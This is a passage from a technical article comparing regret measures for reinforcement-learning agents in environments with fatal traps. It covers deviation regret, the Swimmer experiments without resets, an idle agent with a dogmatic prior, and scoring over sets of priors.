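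They also show how to estimate deviation regret from one stream of experience. The method weights the rewards the agent received by how much more likely its actions would have been under the changed policy. The estimate converges to the true value if the agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability c at every step. Convergence may be very slow, because with c = 0.1 and a horizon of 20 steps, a single weight can be as large as 10^20. The condition is also dangerous in a world with traps, because an agent that keeps a fixed chance of taking every action will eventually complete any fatal sequence that stays within its reach.

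Elelimy and colleagues tried the measure on Swimmer, a simulated robot that researchers usually reset at regular intervals. They removed the resets and trained ten agents for 50 million steps each with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. All ten improved at first but later failed, and none was still learning after about 20 million steps. The deviations were copies of each agent's neural network saved during training. Elelimy and colleagues picked each agent's best copy and estimated the reward it would have earned from various points in the agent's history. After an agent had failed, its best copy nearly always did better. A drop in average reward would have revealed the failure, but the comparison also shows that the agent's own network could have represented a better policy.

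The idle agent also has regret under this measure. If working is harmless, switching to working would gain 0.8 at every step, so the deviation regret is 0.8 however long the agent stays idle. The agent's prior doesn't affect this result, because the calculation uses only the true world.

However, deviation regret does not discourage fatal mistakes. An agent that presses the wrong button loses 1 at the first step, and once it is in Hell, no change of policy would gain anything. Its deviation regret is therefore 1/T, or 0.0001 after 10,000 steps. An agent that presses B when A is nine times as likely to be good also meets the standard, just as it did when Hutter counted wrong decisions. In the worlds of the idle agent, the standard favours recklessness. Working has a deviation regret of at most 0.2/T even if it leads to Hell, whereas the deviation regret of idling may stay at 0.8 forever.

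Elelimy and colleagues address the objection that agents could seek out places where there is nothing to learn. They propose letting the horizon grow over time, so that an agent in such a place eventually incurs regret for not leaving. If no change of policy would help, they consider the agent to be doing the best it can in its world. This is a sensible way to judge the agent's behaviour once it is in Hell, but it does not assess the decision that took the agent there.

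### The candidates in the test worlds

The table gives the score of a Bayes-optimal agent in three cases. At the panel, the agent has p = 0.9 and presses A. The idle agent has the dogmatic prior, although working is in fact harmless. The third agent tries 20-digit passwords in turn at γ = 0.9999. A good measure should assign low regret to the panel and password agents and high regret to the idle agent.

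| Measure | Panel | Idle agent | Passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | 0 in X, 1 in Y | 0.8 | above 0.99 |
| Shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value | 0 | 0* | 0 |
| Epistemic regret, with an allowance of a few bits | 0 | 0 | 0* |
| Regret against the best discoverably safe policy | undefined | 0 | above 0.99 |
| Approximation ratio (1 is best) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst Bayesian regret over a set of priors | 0.3 | 0.79 | above 0.99 |
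| Deviation regret | at most 1/T | 0.8 | 0.97 after a million steps, 0.1 after a hundred million |
| Long-run average reward | 0.9 (highest possible) | 0.2 (highest possible) | 1 (highest possible) |

The asterisks mark two results from the literature. Leike and Hutter proved that a universal prior can be chosen to make the shortfall of inaction arbitrarily close to 0, and Kosoy designed epistemic regret so that an unknown password would not count against the agent. The other entries are calculations from the definitions.

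Only ordinary regret, deviation regret and the regret over a set of priors penalize the idle agent. An agent with a well-founded fear of Hell has the same beliefs as one with a dogmatic prior, so a measure that uses only the agent's prior must give both the same score. Yet idling is prudent if working really does lead to Hell ten times out of eleven. A penalty for bad priors therefore has to depend on something besides the agent's prior. Deviation regret uses the true world, and Pathak's proposal uses other priors.

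One could combine Pathak's set with the shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value and judge an agent by its largest shortfall over the set:

max over w in W of [V*(ξ_w) − V(π, ξ_w)],

where ξ_w is the mixture for w. With the sets used above, pressing A at the panel has a score of 0, since A is the better choice for every p between 0.7 and 0.9. The idle agent has a score of 0.79. The agent that searches for the password has a score of 0 as long as every prior in the set treats all passwords alike. This combination gives the desired result in all three cases, but only because the sets suit them.

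The result is less favourable if the set is chosen by a general rule. Suppose W contains the priors of all machines with sufficiently short compilers to and from the agent's own. With one-bit compilers, pressing A still scores 0, but the idle agent scores only 0.09. With two-bit compilers, the idle agent's score rises to 0.42, but pressing A now scores 0.28, because the set includes priors under which B is the better button. A wider set penalises the dogmatic agent more, but it also penalises an agent with a sound prior for making a sensible choice.
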